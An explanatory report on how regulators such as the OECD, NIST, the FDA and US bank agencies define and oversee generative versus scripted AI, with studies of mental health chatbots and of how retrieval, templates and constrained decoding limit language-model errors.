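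In its explanatory memorandum of March 2024, the OECD says, much as the European Commission later did, that inference can take place while developers are building the system and doesn't require learning from data. The definition therefore covers trained classifiers as well as language models. The OECD meant the definition to be broad and recognises that governments may need further criteria when they use it for a specific purpose.

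ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary published in 2022 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition doesn't require the system to infer anything. Taken alone, it could describe the bank's decision tree, an engineered system that puts content on a screen. The accompanying notes refer to AI techniques, so that reading is probably wrong, but a company that quotes only the definition in a contract could end up arguing about it.

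The 2022 definition can't distinguish a system that composes text from one that selects stored text, because a stored paragraph is also "content". ISO and IEC have drafted an amendment that would extend the vocabulary to cover generative AI.

### The twelve risks in the NIST profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile took its definition from an executive order by President Biden, which defined generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content. South Korea's test is nearly the same. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile remained available for companies to use.

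NIST identifies 12 risks that are "unique to, or exacerbated by" generative AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) puts it. The guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists them all:

- information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning confident false statements, often called hallucinations
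- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes trusting a system too much or becoming attached to it
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems inherited from other companies' models, software or data

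Confabulation is the risk most plausibly unique to generative AI. A stored reply can also be false, but somebody wrote it and can correct it for every later customer. Most of the other risks exist without generative AI. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that NIST acknowledges much of the information relevant to weapons is already public. The concern is that a language model could help people without scientific training analyse and combine it. Scripted chatbots can also raise problems of privacy and emotional attachment, since the bank's keyword chatbot may collect account details and a user may grow fond of Robin.

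Unpredictability isn't one of the twelve risks, though it contributes to several, including confabulation and hateful content. Even perfectly repeatable output wouldn't reduce the electricity used in training or settle a dispute about copyrighted books in the training data.

According to the same guide, NIST was revising the general framework but had not published a second version by May 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST applies that instruction to the profile, the entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias are the most likely to change.

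### Two bank chatbots under each definition

Suppose both of the bank's chatbots answer typed questions from the public about cards and accounts. One uses a trained classifier to select stored replies, and the other uses a language model to write its own.

| Definition | Classifier with stored replies | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| China, deep synthesis (2022) | No | Yes |
| China, generative AI services (2023) | No | Yes |
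| China, human-like interactive services (2026) | No | No, unless it keeps up an emotional interaction |
| South Korea, AI system | Probably | Yes |
| South Korea, generative AI | No | Yes |
| OECD, AI system | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI system | Yes | Yes |
| NIST profile, generative AI | No | Yes |

Making the language model's output exactly repeatable wouldn't change any answer in the last column. Replacing the classifier with a menu would change the OECD's answer to "no" and probably South Korea's and ISO/IEC's as well. Giving either chatbot a synthetic voice would bring it under China's deep synthesis rules, if it wasn't already covered by them.

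## How do medical and bank regulators treat fixed and generative software?

Medical and bank regulators in the United States were checking software long before generative chatbots existed, and neither group uses unpredictable output to decide which software to cover. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at what a product is for, so a scripted therapy program can need the agency's permission while a generative chatbot that only claims to relieve stress may not. The bank agencies look at whether software uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. In April 2026 they excluded both fixed rules and generative AI, for nearly opposite reasons, from their guidance on such software.

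### What the maker intends

The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which the agency quotes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. Neither rule depends on how the software produces its output.

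An app with 60 stored messages and a set of breathing exercises is a medical device if the company advertises it as a treatment for panic disorder, but FDA won't review the same app if it's advertised as a way to unwind after work. Utah's mental health chatbot law exempts scripted output, but the federal definition of a device has no such exemption.

By November 2025, FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices without AI, most of them available only on prescription. Its rules for such therapy software require software validation, hazard analysis, suitable labelling and well-controlled clinical trials, according to the minutes of that month's advisory meeting (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). A newer example is Motivista, a smartphone program for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. FDA cleared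 it for use alongside outpatient care, with support from a phase 3 trial (Kuntz, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, 2026). No general-purpose chatbot has had to pass such a trial, although many people discuss their mental health with one.

### Stress or anxiety disorder?

In January 2026, the FDA revised two documents that help companies work out whether their software is a medical device. Moen (2026), writing for the app maker Veisund in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, found that neither mentions AI.

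One is the guidance on general wellness products, which FDA reissued on 6 January. A company may claim that its product helps with stress management or mental acuity, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder takes the product outside the policy. The product must also be low-risk. The results are roughly these:

| How the app produces its replies | "Helps you manage stress" | "Treats your anxiety disorder" |
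|---|---|---|
| Stored messages | Wellness product | Medical device |
| Language model | Wellness product, if it is low-risk | Medical device |

The lower left cell is the contentious one. At the November meeting, Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, argued that generative wellness apps such as the company's Ash can be low-risk under the existing policy. Zuckerman, who heads the health research organisation NCHR, replied that wellness and treatment overlap, and that vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's point seems stronger for software that accepts any message. A user in crisis can tell Ash about it, however the app is advertised, and Ash will have to respond, whereas the app with the breathing exercises can't receive such a message.

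The other document covers clinical decision support, or software that advises on a patient's care. Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device, provided that it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that the revised guidance may free some uses of language models from review, including risk predictions that FDA would previously have regulated. A therapy chatbot can't use this exclusion because it advises the patient. Even a tool for doctors may be hard to qualify if it runs on a language model. A doctor can check a formula that combines age and blood pressure, but the explanation a language model writes may not be the real basis for its recommendation.

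### Woebot: a scripted chatbot meets the regulator

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, launched the chatbot Woebot in 2017. It taught exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Writers and therapists composed its replies in advance, and software trained to interpret users' messages helped choose among them. Woebot therefore worked much like the bank's trained classifier.

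The early evidence was encouraging but limited. In a trial of 70 young adults, those who used Woebot for two weeks reported a larger fall in depression symptoms than those who received an e-book. In 2021 the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale.

The company also tested a version of Woebot in which a language model wrote some of the replies. About 160 adults used either this version or the rule-based one for two weeks. Users rated the two similarly, and the researchers reported no serious harm from either. But the generative group had only about 80 people, so the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as nearly 4% (3 / 80, at 95% confidence).

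Woebot's company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Darcy, a founder, told the health news outlet STAT that this was mainly because meeting FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation was expensive and difficult, and that AI was moving faster than the regulators. This is one person's account, and money may have been short for other reasons too. Karlin, of the federal health research agency ARPA-H, told FDA's advisers that November that insurers and other payers didn't yet cover fully standalone conversational tools.

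Under the rules, Woebot's maker had to either stay in the wellness category, where it competed with general-purpose chatbots that could talk about anything, or claim to treat depression and pay for the trials. Scripting every reply didn't remove the need for trials, because FDA wants evidence both that a treatment works and that its sentences are safe.

### Therabot: a generative chatbot under supervision

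A team at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot whose language model composes its own replies. Jacobson, one of its developers, told FDA's advisers that the team first trained models on peer-support forum posts and psychotherapy transcripts, but the models gave unsafe or ineffective responses. The team then had experts write training conversations based on CBT. Therabot's users read new text modelled on those conversations, rather than the kind of expert-written replies that Woebot's users read.

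Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, notes that the Therabot group improved more. The average changes in symptom scores were:

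| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

Each row uses a different scale, so the rows can't be compared. The depression scale runs from 0 to 27. People on the waiting list also got better, so the benefit one might credit to Therabot after four weeks is the 3.5-point difference between the groups, not the full 6.13 points.

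Even that figure may overstate the chatbot's benefit, because comparisons with a waiting list tend to make treatments look more effective. People who know they are waiting for help may improve less than people who are getting some other kind of attention. The trial was also short, and the chatbot's developers ran it.

Human supervision matters more for the comparison with scripted software. Jacobson told the committee that staff monitored every message in near real time, while a classifier looked for signs of crisis. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested Therabot and its human monitors together. Without the monitors, nobody would have corrected those 13 replies, and monitoring every message would be very expensive for a company with a million users.

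At the same meeting, Trainum, of the American Psychiatric Association, said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That seems too strong, since a randomised trial with a difference this large is decent evidence that some part of the intervention helped. But the trial doesn't show that generated therapy works better than scripted therapy, because nobody in it used a scripted chatbot.

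### An imaginary prescription

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to advise the agency on generative devices for mental health. FDA asked members to consider a hypothetical prescription app, described in its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The app would run on a language model and treat major depression in adults who weren't in therapy, who would use it alone at home.

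Members thought such an app could reach people in rural areas and shorten waiting times. They also worried about false advice, bias, loss of privacy and missed signs of danger. Before approval, they would want trials that compared the app with something better than a waiting list and counted how often it failed to detect that a patient was at risk. They suggested testing it first with a clinician supervising and only later with patients using it alone.

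FDA then asked about three extensions, and the committee considered all of them much riskier than the prescription app:

- selling the app without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis;
- letting the app diagnose depression and treat it, with no clinician involved;
- letting it do the same for several conditions related to sadness.

Members would consider the first only for mild depression. They objected to the second because a diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and they thought current AI couldn't do these things reliably.

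Much of this advice would also apply to a scripted app. One that diagnosed depression from a nine-question menu could miss a thyroid problem or a suicidal patient. The concerns most specific to generative software are invented advice and changes to the underlying model after approval.

### Changes agreed in advance

A scripted program changes only when somebody edits it, but a company may want to retrain a learned model every few months. Ordinarily, a significant change to a device can require a new application to FDA. But a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

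A therapy app might use a trained classifier to spot messages about self-harm. Its maker could propose to retrain the classifier twice a year and release a new version only if it catches at least 98% of such messages in a fixed set of test cases. Offering the app to teenagers would fall outside that plan and need a new application.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. The agency finalised its guidance on them in August 2025, according to Moen.

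These plans suit a classifier better than a device that relies on another company's language model. The device maker may not know when the supplier will update the model or what the update will change. Covington notes that FDA has asked for ideas on detecting and handling such updates, including contracts and technical controls. Exactly repeatable output wouldn't solve the problem, because a model update could still change the replies.

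### How can FDA test what it can't list?

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. On the paper's web page, the agency stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the paper's definition of generative AI is nearly the same as the one in the NIST profile.

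FDA has warned that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, according to Digital Health Insights. In a 2024 briefing, the agency noted that generative products can give variable outputs for the same inputs, and in 2026 it added that testing every conceivable input may be unreasonable. These are separate problems, because a manufacturer could remove the variation with batch-invariant kernels but would still face an unlimited number of possible questions.

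The FDA's proposed approach is modeled on how medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors, who also can't be tested on every possible case. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that testing would have two parts. Standard sets of test cases would measure the device's knowledge and safety at one point in time. Clinical confirmation would then check its performance with real patients' data, with actors playing patients, or in "shadow" use, where it runs without affecting anyone's care.

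The amount of testing could depend on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be and how independently the software acts. Levels of independence range from giving information, to recommending an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. A scripted insulin pump could score high on both severity and independence, and a generative appointment assistant could score low on both, so neither scale measures how predictable the output is.

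Lenz mainly criticizes FDA for not discussing how manufacturers should set a test's pass mark when output varies. A drug calculator passes if it gives 12 units when the formula gives 12. Many different replies to a grieving patient would be acceptable and many more wouldn't, so somebody first has to decide what separates them. FDA is also considering accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts it will do so readily; in Lenz's experience, it has been reluctant to with other devices.

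Covington notes that FDA doesn't explain which generative tools count as devices. The firm thinks formal policy could take months or years. FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Has FDA authorised a generative device?

The US Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA, which it oversees, had not yet authorised any generative AI device.

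A product from a company called UpDoc appears to contradict this. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June UpDoc announced FDA had cleared the product, which the company describes as the first medical software with language models that talk to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) found the clearance in FDA's public database. The clearance is dated 23 December 2025 and is for managing insulin in adults.

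The most likely explanation is that FDA classified UpDoc by its dosing function. Topflight Apps, a software developer, notes that the agency cleared it under an existing category for drug-dose calculators, with the language model as the interface. Hooper Lundy's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM* reports that the treatment plans follow protocols that clinicians define. If so, the language model handles the conversation while fixed rules determine the dose, and whether UpDoc counts as a generative device depends on whether it is classified by its interface or its dosing function.

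FDA has authorised no chatbot for mental health care, as GAO, Congress's audit office, confirmed in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026. FDA's own statements have sometimes been too broad, however. It said in a 2025 briefing that none of its authorised AI devices was for mental health uses, but Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on FDA's list of those devices.

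Patients can nevertheless legally use one generative therapy device, Limbic's Unpacked, without that authorisation. It provides CBT over the phone with an AI voice. Unpacked is part of TEMPO, a pilot in which FDA exempts selected devices from authorisation before sale while their makers collect data from real use. The makers can later use those data to apply for authorisation, as Innolitics explains. The pilot is for devices that patients use alongside outpatient treatment under a clinician, so Unpacked differs from the device the advisers discussed, which would treat patients at home on its own.

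### What banks mean by a model

Bank regulators worry that banks will lose money through wrong or misused models, a danger they call "model risk". Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fall in value together. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing model risk. It called for independent experts to validate models and for banks to review each one at least once a year.

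The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also called SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from input data. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the 2011 definition also covered mathematical theories and didn't require a method to be complex.

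The agencies then exclude two groups of software from the guidance. One is simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. The other, excluded in a footnote, is generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks in several steps). The agencies confirm in the same footnote that the guidance applies to other AI models.

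For software at the bank with the late card, this gives:

| Software | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card menu with stored replies | No | Fixed rules, no theory behind them |
| Fixed credit-score cutoff that the bank derived from past defaults | Possibly | Statistics support the rule, but it may be too simple |
| Complex formula that estimates loan losses | Yes | Statistical estimate, even though it never varies |
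| Trained classifier with stored replies | Probably | It scores each intent by a statistical method |
| Language model, ordinary sampling | No | Generative AI |
| Language model, exact repetition | No | Still generative AI |

Software isn't exempt from the guidance just because it is deterministic. The loan-loss formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and it is exactly the kind of software the agencies mean to cover. The classifier in the table can send only replies that employees wrote, yet it probably falls within the guidance, while the language model, which can send customers promises no employee wrote, falls outside it. In practice the classifier would need little attention, because the agencies let banks do less oversight of models that have little effect on business decisions, as is the case for a chatbot that answers questions about late cards.

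### Two exclusions, two reasons

The agencies don't say why they left out fixed rules, but the rest of their text suggests a reason. They attribute model risk to assumptions, complexity and data quality. Validation checks whether a model's assumptions hold. The card menu has no assumptions to test, and an employee can check it by reading it.

Bank regulators say they left out generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The usual validation methods also work poorly for it. If a model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, the bank can count the defaults a year later and compare. But a chatbot reply telling a customer to add a card that is late in arriving to their phone contains no estimate to check. Someone who knows whether the bank offers that service has to read it.

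Bank regulators supervise the use of both fixed and generative software. For any tool outside the guidance, the agencies expect a bank to determine controls through its general risk management and governance. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. Consumer protection law also applies when a bank misleads customers about their rights, whether an employee or a language model wrote the statement.

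The guidance excludes language models, but it makes only non-binding recommendations for the models it covers. The agencies aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, dropped the yearly review and promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

### Are the riskiest systems left without guidance?

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 framework, SR 11-7, didn't fit language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It argues that bank examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative tools, and that banks won't know in advance which answers are good enough. The author worries most about chains of agents, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator, and both are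 harder to name for a chain.

A second article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, is more sympathetic to the regulators. According to the article, they left generative AI out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and they also recognised the risk of not using models at all. A detailed rule written for the chatbots of early 2026 might well have been outdated by the end of the year.

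Whether the excluded systems are the riskiest depends on how a bank uses them. A language model that answers questions about cards can mislead one customer at a time, while a faulty loan-loss model, which the guidance covers, can endanger the whole bank. The critics have a stronger case with agents that approve loans or move money, because these can affect the same decisions as a traditional model. If a bank replaces a statistical credit model with a generative agent, the guidance no longer applies, even though the new system is harder to check. The agencies could have avoided this by applying their own idea of materiality, which depends on a model's purpose and its effect on the business, to generative systems.

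*Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies will issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They don't appear to have published it by early December, nearly eight months later.

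## How much unpredictability do retrieval, templates and constrained decoding remove?

These techniques all keep a language model's output closer to material that people have approved, but they leave different kinds of unpredictability. A hybrid system that can send only approved replies cannot write new sentences, but it can send the wrong reply. Constrained decoding guarantees an output's format but not its correctness. With templates and retrieval, the model usually still writes some of the text, and some of what it writes is false.

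### Choosing among approved replies

The most cautious way for the bank to use a language model is to have it pick a stored reply. The program gives the model the customer's message and a numbered list of replies, the model returns a number, and the program sends the matching reply.

Rodrigues and Vas measured how often a model picks wrongly. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, the same 150 intents as their trained classifier but no training examples. It was right on 89.2% of the questions that belonged to an intent, compared with 96.0% for the classifier. It recognised 85.6% of the questions that belonged to none, compared with 58.1% for the classifier.

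Which system makes fewer mistakes therefore depends on how many messages fit no intent. At these rates, if 100 of every 1,000 messages fit no intent, the classifier makes about 78 mistakes and the language model 112. If 300 fit no intent, the classifier makes about 154 and the language model 119. The language model also adapts more easily. Without retraining, it scored 93.9% on the new list of 75 intents that the classifier had failed to handle.

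A list of replies needs an entry for "none of these", and the model has to choose it when no reply fits. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that Google's Gemma failed to choose such an option when it should have in about 29% of its multiple-choice outputs, and Llama in about 14%. The models kept recalculating until they reached one of the listed numbers. Some also worked out the right answer and then selected a different option. These were older models doing reasoning problems, so the rates may not carry over to a bank, but a model could easily make the same mistake with a customer's unusual problem and choose the reply to a more common one.

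Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot of this kind for doctors at a London hospital and described it in *Clean & Clear*. The hospital's guidelines averaged 47 lines each. A small Llama model identified the topic of a doctor's question and then selected lines by number, and the program displayed those lines word for word. In an automatic test the model found every relevant line, but only 43% of the lines it selected were relevant. For questions about a hot swollen joint, the figure was 10%.

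Seven doctors then rated the answers. Of 39 answers to set questions, none was irrelevant and one had a major omission. Of 16 answers to questions the doctors made up themselves, one was irrelevant and another had a major omission. The numbers are small, but an omission can be serious even if every displayed line is accurate. If one line of the hospital's own text recommends a drug and the next lists the patients who mustn't take it, a doctor who sees only the first line gets dangerous advice.

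The model's choice of lines can apparently also change from run to run. Ive and colleagues ran each request five times in the automatic test but only once with the doctors. They expect combining several responses would reduce the major errors.

### Masking forbidden tokens

A model that should return "4" may instead write "I'd suggest reply 4", which the program can't use. Constrained decoding prevents this. The developer first describes the permitted output, often as a JSON schema. JSON is a standard way of writing labelled data, and a schema lists the labels and what may follow each one. Before the model produces each token, the program works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

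$$p'_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} & \text{if } i \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the model's own probability for token *i*, and *A* is the set of allowed tokens.

Suppose the bank wants two fields from the model: an action, which must be "track", "replace", "transfer" or "close", and a reason in free text, which the customer will read. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each action be a single token. When the model reaches the action, the probabilities might be:

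| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| track | 30% | 50.0% |
| replace | 18% | 30.0% |
| transfer | 10% | 16.7% |
| close | 2% | 3.3% |
| anything else | 40% | 0% |

The four actions together have 60% of the probability, so the program divides each action's probability by 0.6 so that they add up to 100%. The model can no longer return a fifth action or conversational text.

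The model can still choose the wrong action. If the card got lost in the post, the right action is "replace". Masking has raised the chance of picking it from 18% to 30%, so the model will pick a wrong action in 70% of draws. At temperature zero it will pick "track" every time, giving the bank the wrong action in the correct format.

The improvement from 18% to 30% is an example of a general result. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer, provided that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the format permits that answer. This is because each rescaling divides the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. The condition about the format matters in practice, because "replace" has a probability of zero if the bank's developers forget to put it on the list.

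The schema barely constrains the reason field. It requires only text between quotation marks, so nearly every token is allowed, and a false promise such as "Your new card will arrive tomorrow" is as valid as a true sentence. A length limit would shorten false promises but wouldn't make them less likely.

The order of the fields also matters. The model writes the action first, so the reason can't affect the choice and may just be a plausible excuse for it. If the reason came first, the model could use it to choose the action. If the bank dropped the reason field, only four outputs would remain, and an employee could write the customer's message for each.

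### Valid format, wrong order

Even the format is guaranteed only if the software supports the whole schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained decoding frameworks on most of its 9,558 real schemas. In one set of schemas with 100 to 500 fields each, an unconstrained small Llama model produced valid output for 13%, and the best open-source framework raised that to 41%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the schemas in that set, but its output for the ones it accepted was always valid. A two-field schema like the bank's is much easier.

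Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested whether valid output was also correct, using a task close to the bank's. Four open-weight models had to turn customers' messages into restaurant orders and decide whether to accept the order, ask a question or refuse for safety. With the schema enforced, every output from every model had a valid format. The results over 300 orders were:

| Model | Valid format | Completely correct | Accepted an order it shouldn't have |
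|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

One of Gemma's mistakes was to accept an order for satay noodles from a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. The scoring was strict, because one wrong detail made the whole order incorrect, and the menu was small and artificial. The last column is more worrying because it counts only orders the kitchen should never have received. The strongest model made no such mistake with the schema enforced, so a better model helped more than a stricter format. When Li asked that model for the format instead of enforcing it, the model got 83.0% of orders right, which is not significantly different from the 81.3% it got with enforcement.

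*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that call other software. For one Qwen model, enforcing a schema raised the share of validly formatted calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Enforcing the schema did not change correctness for a Llama model and a Mistral model whose calls already had a valid format.

Trying again doesn't help much either. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a program can detect broken JSON and request another attempt, but it has no sign that anything is wrong when the format is valid and the answer isn't. Li's remedy is for ordinary code to check each order against the menu and the safety rules, and refuse it if a check fails. The bank could likewise block "close" whenever its records show that the card hasn't arrived. Such a rule is scripted, so it is easy to test, but it stops only the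 mistakes somebody anticipated.

### Does masking distort the model's choices?

Earlier research suggested that models reason less well when they must write in a fixed format. Two papers from 2026 attribute most of this loss to the prompt. *The Format Tax* found only a small gap between masked and unmasked output when both followed a prompt asking for the same format. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that, with matching prompts and formats, masking consistently maintained or improved accuracy. Geng and colleagues had already seen small gains. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 80.1% to 83.8% with Guidance, a framework whose project also publishes the benchmark.

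Masking can nevertheless change which valid output is most likely, because the program checks only whether a token is allowed now, not which outputs can follow from it. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The format allows all 16 strings that start with 1 but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000. The model gives every string the same probability, so each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17.

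With masking, the model picks 0 or 1 as the first digit with equal probability, since both are allowed. If it picks 0, the program forces four more zeros. So 00000 comes up half the time, more than eight times as often as it should.

This is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. Before masking, each of the 32 possible strings had a probability of 1/32. The 16 valid strings that start with 1 still have that probability, so masking hasn't made any of them less likely. All the probability of the forbidden strings has gone to 00000.

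Something similar could happen at the bank if the model has to reproduce a stored reply word for word. Suppose the only reply that begins with "Sorry" is "Sorry we can't help with that". A model that would otherwise have written "Sorry your card is late" would produce "Sorry" and then have to complete the refusal. Having the model return a reply number avoids this problem, as long as each number is a single token.

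Özgü and colleagues trained a small additional program to estimate where each token is likely to lead. By their measure, it reduced the distortion to between a fifth and a quarter of its former size, and it took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. The correction brings the output closer to the model's own probabilities for valid outputs, which is useful only to the extent that the model gives better outputs higher probabilities.

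### Templates with generated blanks

A template fixes most of a reply and leaves gaps, as in "We posted your card on [date]. [Advice]." How unpredictable the reply is depends on what fills the gaps. If the program copies the date from the bank's records, that part is effectively scripted. If a language model extracts the date from the customer's emails, constrained decoding can ensure that the model returns a date, but not that the date is correct. If the model writes the advice, that part can contain anything.

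*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately models fill in such blanks. It gave 21 models a document, a question and a schema, and compared each value in their output with the correct one. The best scores were 83.0% of values correct on text passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on recorded meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as transcripts, so they didn't have to process images or audio, but the meeting transcripts were long.

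GPT-5.4, which came first overall, produced output in a valid format 99.3% of the time, but only 46.9% of its outputs had every value right. These figures somewhat overstate the problem for a bank. "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American", as did a list with the right items in the wrong order. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could.

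They also observe that a false value is harder to spot in a correctly formatted field than in ordinary prose. Templates make this worse for customers, because a wrong date in a paragraph that the bank's lawyers approved looks as though the lawyers approved the date too.

### How retrieval works, and where it fails

In retrieval-augmented generation, the program looks up documents before the model writes. The bank would first split its help pages into short passages and index them, either by keyword or by converting each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a customer asks about a late card, the program finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes a reply based on them.

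Each step can go wrong. The program may find a passage about late payments instead of late cards. It may find a passage on the right topic that doesn't answer the question, so the model guesses. Or the passage may say that customers can add a new card to their phone once they have activated the card, and the model leaves out the condition.

The term "retrieval-augmented" is sometimes used for a more restricted design. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), on chatbots for patients, describes retrieval-augmented systems that fetch the most relevant answer from a collection of approved documents. If the program displays that answer unchanged, it is choosing among approved replies, and its developers mainly have to test how well it matches answers to questions.

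Some companies once marketed retrieval as a cure for invented answers. LexisNexis, for example, promised lawyers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), published in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in 2025, reports a test of three commercial legal research tools in spring 2024, using 202 publicly preregistered questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third.

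Westlaw's tool made this kind of error with a genuine source when it reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in things they made in the online game Second Life. The words are in the judgment, but the court was describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. Retrieval had worked, but the model attributed the company's position to the court.

Models make such mistakes even when they aren't asked to search. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that models produced something unfaithful to a text they had been given at rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for a Qwen model.

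### Newer measurements of unsupported claims

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four language models and asked the resulting eight systems 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. They split each answer into claims and checked each one. On data protection, the worst system made at least one unsupported claim in 48.3% of its answers. The best, which paired GPT-5 with keyword search, did so in 20.1% of its answers on data protection and 8.3% on the civil code.

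Only 1.5% of the best system's claims about data protection were unsupported. Its answers contained 17.9 claims on average, however, so small risks added up. If errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be

$$1 - 0.985^{17.9} \approx 24\%$$

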